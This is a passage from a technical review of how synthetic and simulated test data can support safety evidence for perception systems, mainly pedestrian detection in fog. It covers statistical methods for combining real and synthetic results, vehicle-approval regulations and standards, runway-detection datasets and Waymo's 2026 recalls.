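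If appearance and output were unrelated to evidence, about 13.5% of cases, or roughly 390, would fall into the same category by chance, so most of the 426 cases are to be expected. A good match in appearance and output therefore had almost no relation to the evidence. The "good" matches were also good only compared with the others. Average agreement on lane lines was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lane-line case that the team chose as an illustration scored 0.20.

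Output agreement was also only weakly correlated with evidence distance. The correlation would be strongly negative if matching outputs implied matching evidence, but it was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 pairs from two drives that the generators had not seen in training, it was −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02, respectively.

The lack of correlation could mean that the measure is only noise, so the team tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read its angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's evidence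 distance from the original was also about twice the second's. The measure can therefore detect a large change in the evidence the steering network uses. A similar test did not work for the other two models.

Smaller differences are less trustworthy. When Safaei and colleagues made the maps by another common method, the two sets of distances agreed well for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Training the generators to reduce the evidence distance was not significantly better than ordinary training, although a lighter method had helped in the group's earlier work. All the pairs come from five drives in one dataset.

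The study also leaves open whether a large evidence distance predicts a wrong test result. The distance was almost uncorrelated with the difference between a pair's outputs, so it can't help much in predicting whether those outputs differ. To be useful for prediction, it would have to predict failures in other scenes, for example when the odd pattern in the sky is absent, and nobody has yet shown that it does. Until then, the measure is best used as the team proposes, to pick out pairs for an engineer to inspect. Processing the whole set took about 50 minutes on one graphics card.

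### A contrast from robot manipulation

Robot-arm researchers can repeat a real task many times at little risk, so they have more direct comparisons between simulation and reality, but their results vary widely. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine models in simulation and in reality and found rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure, where 1 means an identical order. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation over nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, after adjusting the simulated arm to move like the real one.

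*GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates. Success rates were lower in the simulator than in reality in all eight comparisons, averaging 41% against 50% for one type of model and 43.5% against 55% for the other. But wherever one model did better in reality, the same model also did better in the simulator. Each real success rate comes from only ten trials.

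The choice of models explains part of the variation. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included good and bad models, which makes it easy to get the order roughly right. In the ranking by Liu and colleagues, eight of the nine models succeeded in fewer than 5% of real trials, so one or two lucky runs could change the order. Similarly, a simulator that correctly ranks a ten-year-old detector against a current one may still fail to rank this month's version against last month's, which is the comparison developers usually need.

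### What a test in bad weather would require

None of these driving studies compares real bad weather with simulated bad weather. Ul Haq and colleagues' matched drives are all sunny, KITTI's recordings are mostly sunny, and *SSP* varies the event rather than the weather. Segonne and Duthon came closest by testing computed fog against fog made in a chamber. They compared average scores, but similar recordings could show whether computed fog hides the same people at the same distances as real fog.

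Such a test would need a second recording of each real scene. Whether a detector finds a faint pedestrian can depend on sensor noise or the position of the pedestrian's arms, so even two real recordings will not produce identical lists of misses. If only 30 of the 50 real misses in the earlier example recur when the team records the scenes again, the 10 misses that the synthetic test exposed should be judged against 30, because a synthetic test can't be expected to reproduce more of the real misses than a second real recording does.

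Measuring the share of real misses that a synthetic test exposes would also require many real misses. With 50 real misses, of which the synthetic test exposes 10, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 11% to 33%. In the estimated test set of 34 pedestrians in fog at night, the detector missed only four. If the synthetic versions exposed two of those, the interval would run from 15% to 85%. Estimating only the average miss rate is easier, because a statistical correction can use all the real-synthetic pairs, including those in which the detector succeeded.

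## Combining synthetic and real test results in one estimate

A developer who wants a detector's average miss rate can start with the real scenes alone. If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, it gets through n independent scenes, with one pedestrian in each, without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a detector misses nobody in 300 scenes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss raises that bound to about 1.6%.

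Synthetic scenes can't improve on the 3/n bound unless the developer assumes something about the simulator. Suppose a fault appears only with real sensors, in one scene in 100. A test on 300 real scenes has a 5% chance of missing it, and adding a million synthetic scenes wouldn't reduce that chance.

### The price of a bound for every cell

Establishing the bound separately for each cell, or combination of conditions, requires many scenes. The earlier six-parameter table has 30 combinations of weather and object, which need 9,000 scenes at 300 each. Adding light raises the total to 36,000, and covering all 4,320 full combinations would take about 1.3 million.

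Thirty separate 95% bounds also don't give 95% confidence that all 30 hold. For that, each cell would need about 640 scenes without a miss. Seeing Through Fog has an estimated 225 labelled pedestrians in dense fog at night. Even if all 225 were independent and a detector found every one, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.3%.

### Correcting the synthetic average

Suppose the developer has 200 pairs, each a real scene and its synthetic copy, and 20,000 more synthetic scenes of the same kind. The detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the real scenes, 7% in their synthetic copies and 8% in the extra synthetic scenes. The miss rate is on average 2 points lower in the real scenes than in their copies, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 2% = 6%. In other words, the paired scenes were slightly easier than average, so the real figure of 5% is probably a little low.

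The full correction is too large if synthetic scores track real ones poorly. The method of control variates scales it by a weight b:

estimate = F + b(G′ − G),

where F is the real average over the n pairs, G the synthetic average over the same pairs, and G′ the synthetic average over the N extra scenes. With b = 1 the estimate is 6%, and with b = 0 it is the real 5%.

Let s² and g² be the variances of the real and synthetic scores and r their correlation within pairs. The variance of the estimate is

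(s² − 2brsg + b²g²)/n + b²g²/N.

It is smallest when b = (rs/g) × N/(N + n), and then equals

(s²/n)(1 − r²N/(N + n)).

Without synthetic data, the variance would be s²/n, so dividing n by the bracketed term gives the number of real scenes that would be equally precise on their own. The table gives this number for n = 200 and N = 20,000. Its middle column shows how many of 50 real misses would also occur in the synthetic copies if the miss rate were 5% in both the real and synthetic data.

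| Correlation | Real misses repeated in the synthetic copy, of 50 | The 200 real scenes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 10 | 205 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 220 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 1,010 |

The top row is the earlier example of 1,000 paired scenes, in which the two miss rates matched exactly. In that example, 20,000 synthetic scenes would add as much precision as five real ones. Rendering more would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.7, going from 20,000 synthetic scenes to an unlimited number would add only about as much precision as four more real scenes.

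The formula also fails when misses are very rare. If the 200 pairs include no real miss, the developer can't calculate a correlation, and the estimated error is misleadingly zero. The 3/n bound, 1.5%, is then the better figure to report. Control variates work better for scores that vary from scene to scene, such as the distance at which the detector first finds a pedestrian.

### Prediction-powered inference

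*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the same kind of correction for studies that combine a few measurements with many machine-learning predictions. Here, the synthetic result serves as the prediction of the real one. The method's intervals are valid however poor the predictions are, but poor predictions can make them wider. For an average, the original method amounts to setting b = 1. If real and synthetic scores vary equally, this makes the estimate more precise only when their correlation is above about 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the estimate from 200 real scenes would be only about as precise as one from 140 real scenes without the correction.

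*PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses the weight from the data, and describes the result as essentially never worse than using the real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only with enough pairs, because estimating the weight adds error. For normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 pairs and 0.18 with 34, the size of the earlier test set for fog at night. Misses are not normally distributed, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but at a correlation of 0.16 the method would probably make the estimate from such a small test set worse.

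Choosing the weight and calculating the error from the same pairs also makes the interval too narrow. When Mani and colleagues tested such intervals on protein-structure data with 20 labelled examples, the intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time. The remedy is to split the pairs in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Splitting raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.10 for 200 pairs.

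### Savings on roads and on robots

The largest reductions in the amount of real testing needed come from driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Its intersection data consisted of 138 real passages with simulated copies, plus 781 passages that were only simulated. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.995, and the 138 pairs gave as tight an interval as 807 real scenes. On curvy roads, 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations reduced the variance by 69.5%.

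Developers shouldn't expect a similar correlation for missed pedestrians. How close another vehicle comes probably depends mostly on the recorded traffic, which the simulator copies. Whether a detector finds a barely visible pedestrian in fog also depends on contrast and sensor noise, which simulators reproduce less well.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and combining them reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculated that 145 pairs could replace 200 real tests. But the 50 training pairs also required real tests, so the total was 195, only five fewer than before.

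*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. Its method, SureSim, uses intervals that are valid for any number of tests. With 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.72, it reduced the number of real tests needed by just over 25%. Under the control-variate formula, the reduction would be nearly 50%, so using intervals that are valid in small samples can remove much of the expected saving.

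With another robot policy, the saving was about 20% at a correlation of 0.59. The tests placed objects in four starting positions, one of which was harder than the rest both in reality and in simulation. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hard position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation had reproduced the gap between the hard position and the easier ones, but it did not predict real results among the easier ones. The same could happen with weather. A correlation of 0.7 across clear and foggy scenes may show only that fog is harder in both kinds of test, so it is a poor guide to the correlation within fog.

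*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *Sim2Val*, removes the need to pair each real test with a simulated copy. It trains a network to predict a driving system's score from the camera image and the car's motion, and uses that prediction instead. To evaluate a system in Germany, the researchers trained the network mostly on results from the United States and reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. Using results from earlier versions of a driving system, they reduced it by 38.4% for a new version, although that test used a simulated score in place of the real one. The American results improve only the prediction, so the correction still requires real results from Germany.

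### Betting on the next real test

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators to decide how much each real result should count. Before each real test, a program combines the forecasts of many simulators into a mean m and a variance v, and compares m with the running estimate τ. It then bets that the next result will lie on the same side of τ as m does, with a stake of

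λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls caution. If the running estimate is 0.40, the forecast 0.50, the variance 0.20 and λ = 1, the stake is 0.5. After the test, the program puts more trust in the simulators whose forecasts fitted the result. The final estimate is the average of the real results, each weighted by its stake, so the method needs no pairs.

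Independent tests under the same conditions have the same variance, so unequal weights alone can't make their average more precise. Any gain has to come from the forecast. Stakes shrink as the running estimate approaches the forecast, so the estimate tends to settle near it. This improves the estimate if the trusted simulators are roughly right but makes it worse if they are all wrong in the same direction.

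The experiments fit this explanation. For 119 real trials of a robot arm, Mahboob and colleagues used generic probability distributions as the "simulators" because no simulator matched the task. Most sets of distributions gave a more accurate estimate than the plain average, but a deliberately biased set did not. They also evaluated a simulated humanoid robot and counted how often the betting estimate came closer to the true value than the plain average. These counts don't show how many real tests a developer would save. None of the experiments used a simulator with detailed camera images.

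The program also tracks its imaginary wealth. If the forecasts contain no useful information, this wealth has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more times the starting amount, so strong growth is evidence that the simulators help.

Chen and Weng (2026) turn this into a confidence interval in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. Their program bets against every possible value of the average and rules a value out once the bets against it have multiplied the initial stake by 20. The remaining values form a 95% interval, which is valid no matter how bad the simulators are or when the developer stops testing. It was 51.6% narrower on average than the intervals from nine other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 tests or fewer. Several of those methods use no simulator, and some give wide intervals by design, so the simulators probably account for only part of the gain.

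Even a good simulator can't push this interval below the 3/n bound either. To rule out a miss rate of 10%, the program bets that the detector will find the next pedestrian. The largest allowed stake multiplies the program's wealth by 1/0.9 for each pedestrian found, so the detector must find 29 in a row for that wealth to reach the required 20. The formula for real data alone also requires 29.

### Pairs that represent the road

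All corrections that use pairs assume that the pairs are a fair sample of the conditions in question. If a team records its pairs in light fog, the measured difference doesn't apply to dense fog. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as largely untestable from the data, so the team has to justify it by explaining how it chose the scenes.

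The extra synthetic scenes must have the same mix of conditions as the pairs. Suppose a developer replaces the 20,000 scenes in the earlier example with scenes from a program that generates half-hidden pedestrians more often, and the synthetic miss rate rises from 8% to 20%. With b = 1, the estimate becomes 5% + (20% − 7%) = 18%, although the detector hasn't changed.

The scenes must also be independent. If the 200 pairs are frames from 20 encounters, the effective sample size may be closer to 20. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) leaves clustered data, which would include frames from the same drive, to future work. In the meantime, a developer can average the results across each encounter's frames and use the number of encounters as the sample size.

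If engineers adjust the simulated fog until it matches the 200 real scenes, simulated and real results will differ less on those scenes than on new ones, and a correction estimated from the same scenes will be too small. Engineers therefore need separate pairs of simulated and real scenes for calibration and for the final estimate.

A weak correlation between synthetic and real results is less harmful, because it mainly widens the interval if there are enough representative pairs. It becomes a problem when a developer sets the number of real tests using an earlier detector's correlation and the new detector's correlation is lower.

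### Cells without real data

A cell with no real scenes has no pairs, so the developer can't measure a correction for it. More advanced versions of prediction-powered inference allow some groups to have fewer real results than others, but Song and colleagues explain that every group must have a reasonable chance of being included.

Any estimate for an empty cell therefore relies on data from other cells. Suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians in synthetic dense fog at night, where the developer has no real data. The real miss rate is 3 points higher than the synthetic one in dense fog by day, and 1 point lower on clear nights. Adding both corrections gives an estimate of 14%. But the standard fog formula omits the glow around lamps and headlights, which appears only in fog at night, so neither correction accounts for it.

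*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) presents a more formal method, which assumes that related tasks are interchangeable. If a developer has measured the correction in 19 cells and the empty cell is interchangeable with them, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the empty cell's correction is larger than all 19. The largest measured correction is therefore a 95% upper bound. The assumption is weak because cells are rarely empty by chance. The rare and dangerous conditions that lack recordings may also be the ones that simulators reproduce worst.

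### One failure rate from many cells

A developer can combine the cells into an overall failure rate with the kind of weighted sum that Moustafa and colleagues use for expected loss:

overall rate = Σ (frequency of cell × failure rate in cell).

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to image classifiers, using small regions of the input space as cells.

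The sum includes any extrapolated figure as if it were measured. Suppose dense fog at night accounts for 0.01% of scenes with a pedestrian, and the miss rate over all other scenes is 0.01%. Supporting that miss rate would take about 30,000 independent real scenes without a miss.

| Miss rate in dense fog at night | Added to the overall rate | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (extrapolated) | 0.0014% | 0.011% |
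| 60% | 0.006% | 0.016% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.020% |

If the true miss rate in the empty cell were 60%, the overall rate would be about 40% higher than the developer's estimate. The confidence interval would not reflect this difference, because it leaves out the error in the borrowed correction. With 20,000 synthetic scenes in the cell, the margin on the synthetic miss rate of 12% is only about half a percentage point.

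An empty cell with a frequency of 0.01% could add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which would hardly matter if the detector missed 1% of pedestrians elsewhere. It matters when the required overall miss rate is close to the cell's frequency, or when there are many empty cells. A hundred such cells could add a full percentage point.

A developer can avoid extrapolating by assuming that the detector misses everyone in the empty cells, which adds the full frequency of those cells to the total. This still requires knowing how often those conditions occur. Weather stations record how often dense fog occurs at night, but not how many pedestrians are out in it.

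## What synthetic coverage can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. Developers who have filled their whole coverage table with synthetic scenes may be tempted to argue like this:

1. The parameters in the table capture everything that affects the detector.
2. The test set samples every relevant combination of their values.
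3. The detector passes in each combination.
4. The detector does at least as well on real data as on synthetic data.
5. The detector is therefore safe across the operating domain.

Synthetic data can supply most of the evidence about how the listed parameters were sampled and whether the perception system passed the tests. They provide much less evidence about whether the parameter list is complete or whether real-world results would be as good, and the safety conclusion depends just as heavily on those two premises.

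### What would defeat each premise

A team can support its parameter list with hazard checklists such as CV-HAZOP, analyses of past failures and reports from the road. It can also test the list by rendering many scenes that share the same value for each listed parameter. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only half of them, something that isn't on the list must be affecting detection. This test reveals only factors that the simulator varies, so it can't show that drops on the lens matter if every simulated lens is clean.

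Full pairwise coverage can't support a claim about all combinations, since it can leave out three-way combinations such as pedestrians in dense fog at night. One scene per combination is also too few. A detector that misses 10% of the pedestrians in a given combination has a 90% chance of passing a test with one such scene, and a 12% chance of getting through 20 without a miss.

The team should set the pass mark before the test and use scenes that are new to the detector. If engineers add the failed scenes to the training set and repeat the same test, the detector may pass because it has learned those scenes.

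To show that real results are at least as good as synthetic ones, the team needs paired data from the cell in question. Results from elsewhere are a poor guide because synthetic tests can make performance look either worse or better than it is. Computed fog was harder on Segonne and Duthon's detector than chamber fog, while the simulator used by Stocco and colleagues understated failures from corrupted images. Matching outputs can also mislead, because a model may base them on different parts of the real and synthetic images.

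Even if all four premises hold, the argument covers only detection. A vehicle can detect a pedestrian and still brake too late, so the safety case also needs evidence about planning and control.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim in a safety case is that the developer designed the dataset systematically. A parameter list, a coverage figure and a record of how the developer chose each scene are enough to support it. Synthetic data help a great deal with this claim, but a detector trained on a well-designed dataset may still perform badly.

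A developer who claims that synthetic data improved the detector needs to train one version with the synthetic images and one without, for the same amount of time, and compare them on real test data. This comparison shows only which version is better, and both may still perform too poorly for use on the road.

A safety case can also claim that the team searched for failures and dealt with those it found. Simulation suits this search because a program can try thousands of scenes and concentrate on those where the detector performs worst. The claim is weak if the search could not have found the failures that matter, so the team should test the search against known failures. For example, if the detector has missed 20 pedestrians in real recordings, engineers can count how many of those situations the search finds without using those recordings as input.

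Real tests are needed to claim that the real failure rate is below a given figure. For example, supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 real scenes without a miss. Synthetic results can make the estimate more precise only if comparisons on paired real and synthetic scenes show that synthetic results track real ones.

A safety case is flawed when its evidence supports one of these claims but its conclusion states another. For example, "We tested 100% of pairwise combinations" describes the design of a test set, but a reader could easily take it as a statement about risk.

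### What a simulated failure or pass is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 paired scenes, the real and synthetic tests each had 50 misses, with 10 in common. The chance of a real miss is 5% for a scene picked at random, 20% if the detector failed on the synthetic version, and 4.2% if it passed, which is only slightly lower than without the synthetic test.

Engineers can also stage the 50 failed scenes on a test track, where they would expect about ten real misses, compared with two or three from 50 scenes picked at random. The other 40 real misses are among the 950 scenes that the detector passed in simulation, and engineers can't tell from the simulation which ones they are.

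A better simulator can make a pass stronger evidence. If the synthetic test had exposed 45 of the 50 real misses, a pass would lower the chance of a real miss from 5% to about 0.5%. But the developer would first have to use real pairs from the same conditions to show that the simulator is that good.

Simulated failures can also be false alarms, for example when fog completely hides a pedestrian who still has a bounding box. These take engineering time to investigate, but they are less serious than false passes, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road.

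### Conditions that are too dangerous to test enough

The case for simulation is strongest where real tests would endanger people. There are too few recordings of pedestrians in dense fog at night to establish a 1% bound. A team could safely stage more encounters only with dummies, but a few dummies would not represent hundreds of different people.

Aviation has the same problem. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, note that collecting flight data outside normal conditions can be dangerous and that regulations may restrict it heavily. A flight simulator can show the same runway from thousands of positions, including on approaches that would be unsafe to fly.

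Real tests are also imperfect models of the road. Dummies don't move like people, and in Cerema's chamber a change of a few metres in visibility noticeably changed a detector's score. Developers who don't use simulation therefore still have to extrapolate, and from far fewer situations.

These are good reasons to include simulated tests, but they don't make passing one stronger evidence of real-world performance. If real tests are impossible and nobody knows how well the simulator predicts real results, the developer can require a wide safety margin or exclude the condition from the operating domain.

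### The European rules on simulator credibility

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 allows manufacturers to use evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads for approval, but not from simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they apply to the operating domain, including tests with a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h. Testers are to avoid endangering people or badly damaging the vehicle where another means of validation is available.

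The minimum tests specify road layouts, targets and speeds, but not fog, rain or darkness. A separate clause requires that the selected tests sufficiently cover environmental influences and that the perception system be adequately robust in adverse conditions. The authority therefore has to decide how much of that evidence must come from physical tests.

Manufacturers that use simulation must show that the toolchain is credible. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and how well it suits the operating domain. The result defines the envelope of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the tool. For example, a developer who has compared simulated and real detections only in daytime fog with a visibility of 50 m has little basis for including night fog in the envelope.

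The comparison must use stated metrics, such as detection rate, but the regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and must justify it for the purpose of the test. This flexibility is sensible, because a simulator used to pick track tests can be less accurate than one used to replace them. However, a reader can learn very little from the term "validated simulator" without knowing the threshold and the conditions behind it.

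A manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how it affects the results. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Suppose paired tests show that a detector's recall is 0.04 lower on real data than in simulation, but the difference could plausibly be as large as 0.07. The manufacturer should require a recall of at least 0.97 in simulation to support a real recall of 0.90.

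The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way outside them. This requirement is especially hard to meet because no comparison within the validated range can prove that the simulator works beyond it, which is where developers want to use it. The sensitivity analysis that the regulation also requires can identify settings with a large effect on the results, but not a physical effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the glow around street lamps in fog.

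The regulation allows manufacturers to use coverage of parameter combinations as evidence that they have checked the simulator for unstable or unrealistic behaviour. This is a weaker claim than saying the vehicle is safe in every combination.

The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* adds requirements for automated valet parking and prepares for approval of such vehicles in unlimited numbers, but leaves the credibility rules unchanged.

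### The UN regulation in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN vehicle-standards forum approved a regulation on automated driving systems that requires manufacturers to present a safety case and operate a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185. The forum also adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

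Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, because the six-month period for objections runs until the end of January 2027. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley on the draft of the companion text, explains that the draft relies on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy such rules just by reaching a certain coverage percentage. An assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's safety argument.

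### Standards for the dataset

Several industry standards cover parts of the same argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the system is not capable enough for the situation. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe how ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a driving dataset, from safety requirements through design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks the dataset against its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. A dataset whose coverage gaps are filled with synthetic scenes could pass verification but fail validation.

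The standard lists properties that a dataset should have, including completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. As an example of an incomplete dataset, Abbaspour and colleagues describe one that has no night images for a system that operates at night. Synthetic images can fill that gap. But a dataset with the same number of scenes in every cell doesn't represent real traffic, so a developer may need one test set for finding weaknesses and another for estimating average performance.

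Independence requires that no information leak between training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues cite two common violations: splitting consecutive video frames between the sets, and recording both sets in the same streets and weather. Simulators add another risk because they reuse assets, as FogDrive does. A developer can reserve some towns, vehicles and pedestrian models for testing, but both sets will still share the simulator's errors.

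Abbaspour and colleagues recommend turning each property into measurable requirements and linking these to the system's safety requirements. For pedestrians in fog at night, a developer might require 500 examples from at least 50 separate encounters, with no street or person appearing in both the training and test sets. Real and synthetic examples should have separate minimums, because otherwise 500 synthetic examples alone could meet the requirement.

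They also treat maintenance as part of dataset safety. After launch, developers can monitor the detector's confidence and the features of incoming images for signs that conditions no longer match the training data. Such monitoring can reveal a condition missing from the original list, though a detector may be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images.

### Runways in aviation

In a discussion paper for civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly defines AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes controls on how developers select and label data and on whether the data are representative. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) states that the operating domain of the machine-learning component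 must also provide a framework for choosing and preparing its data.

EASA's concept paper first covered AI that assists or cooperates with people. The draft of a new issue (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August, extends this guidance to systems that may operate without a person present. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Runway detection is a useful test case because real images are scarce and part of the operating domain is clearly defined by geometry, as a cone of acceptable approach positions. *LARD* (2023) introduced a public dataset with 14,433 synthetic training images made in Google Earth Studio. Its original test set had 2,221 synthetic images but only 103 real images from landing videos. Later versions have about 1,800 real images.

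*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to 260 airports and five image generators. It covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with the aircraft no more than 3° to either side. Sampling 30 positions per runway for each generator should have produced nearly 150,000 images, but about 110,000 remained after quality control. Some of the discarded images placed the camera inside a hillside, and others lacked runway markings. Airports in hilly terrain may therefore have fewer images than planned, so developers should measure coverage after removing faulty images.

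The team also labelled runways just outside the approach cone. A detector trained only on runways inside the cone found 57% of these, while one trained on both kinds found 95%. Since an aircraft can drift across the boundary during an approach, a test that stops at the edge of the operating domain may miss a sudden drop in performance.

Training on images from all five generators gave the best average results. A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four generators. All the tests used synthetic images, so they don't measure how well the detectors work on real footage. The test images were also limited to good weather because some of the generators can't produce night or bad weather.

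Chigot and colleagues had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 airports and made 10,000 synthetic ones in X-Plane 12, half of them at night. They tested on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime images from real footage of eight airports that were in neither training set.

| Training images | AP, real day | AP, real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
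| Both, mixed at random | 0.668 | 0.434 |
| Both, with feature alignment | 0.675 | 0.438 |

This is good evidence that synthetic images improved runway detection at night. Whether the night images caused the improvement is less clear, because Chigot and colleagues report only daytime scores for the detectors they trained with synthetic daytime images only. Some of the gain at night may come from the much larger number of airports in the synthetic set.

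The results also show that better training doesn't prove a detector performs adequately. The best detector scored 0.44 at night compared with 0.68 by day, and the developers know this only because they had real night images for testing. Those 200 images came from eight airports, so the night score is less certain than the number of images might suggest.

In the study by Chigot and colleagues, training on X-Plane images worked much better than the *LARD 2.0* results would suggest. Training on synthetic images alone gave about the same score on real daytime images as training on real ones. The two studies used different detectors and datasets, and Chigot and colleagues started with a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Still, a developer should not assume that a detector's results on another simulator's images, good or bad, predict its results on real footage.

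### Floods and roadworks in Waymo's 2026 recalls

Two Waymo recalls show how faults can remain until a system is on the road, even when they arise in conditions most engineers would list. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

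In this case, the system detected the flood water but failed to respond correctly, so it would have passed a synthetic test of detection alone. To expose the fault, a simulation would have had to include the car's response and count anything other than stopping or avoiding the water as a failure.

The other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. These events were at least partly perception failures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The report attributes this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

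Waymo's remedy addressed both possible causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, and all its driverless vehicles had it by 29 June.

The European regulation's minimum tests also include road maintenance marked by signs and cones. A coverage table could have had its "construction zone" cell filled without including a closed ramp, or cones beside a lane where the car was avoiding something else. The recall reports don't describe Waymo's earlier simulations, so they don't show whether its tests lacked these situations or included them and gave the wrong result.

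The European regulation requires manufacturers to use such events to check the original approval. Manufacturers must report safety-critical occurrences without delay and show each year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-launch assessment. Developers can also recreate an event in simulation and vary the water depth, the position of the cones or the car's speed to see whether a fix works beyond the original case.

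On the day of the flood, Waymo also narrowed its operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. A developer can also narrow the domain before launch by excluding any cell that has only synthetic evidence. If it excludes dense fog at night, for example, it does not need to prove that the detector works in those conditions. But fog can form between weather stations, so the developer still needs evidence that the vehicle can recognise when visibility is falling below the limit and stop safely.
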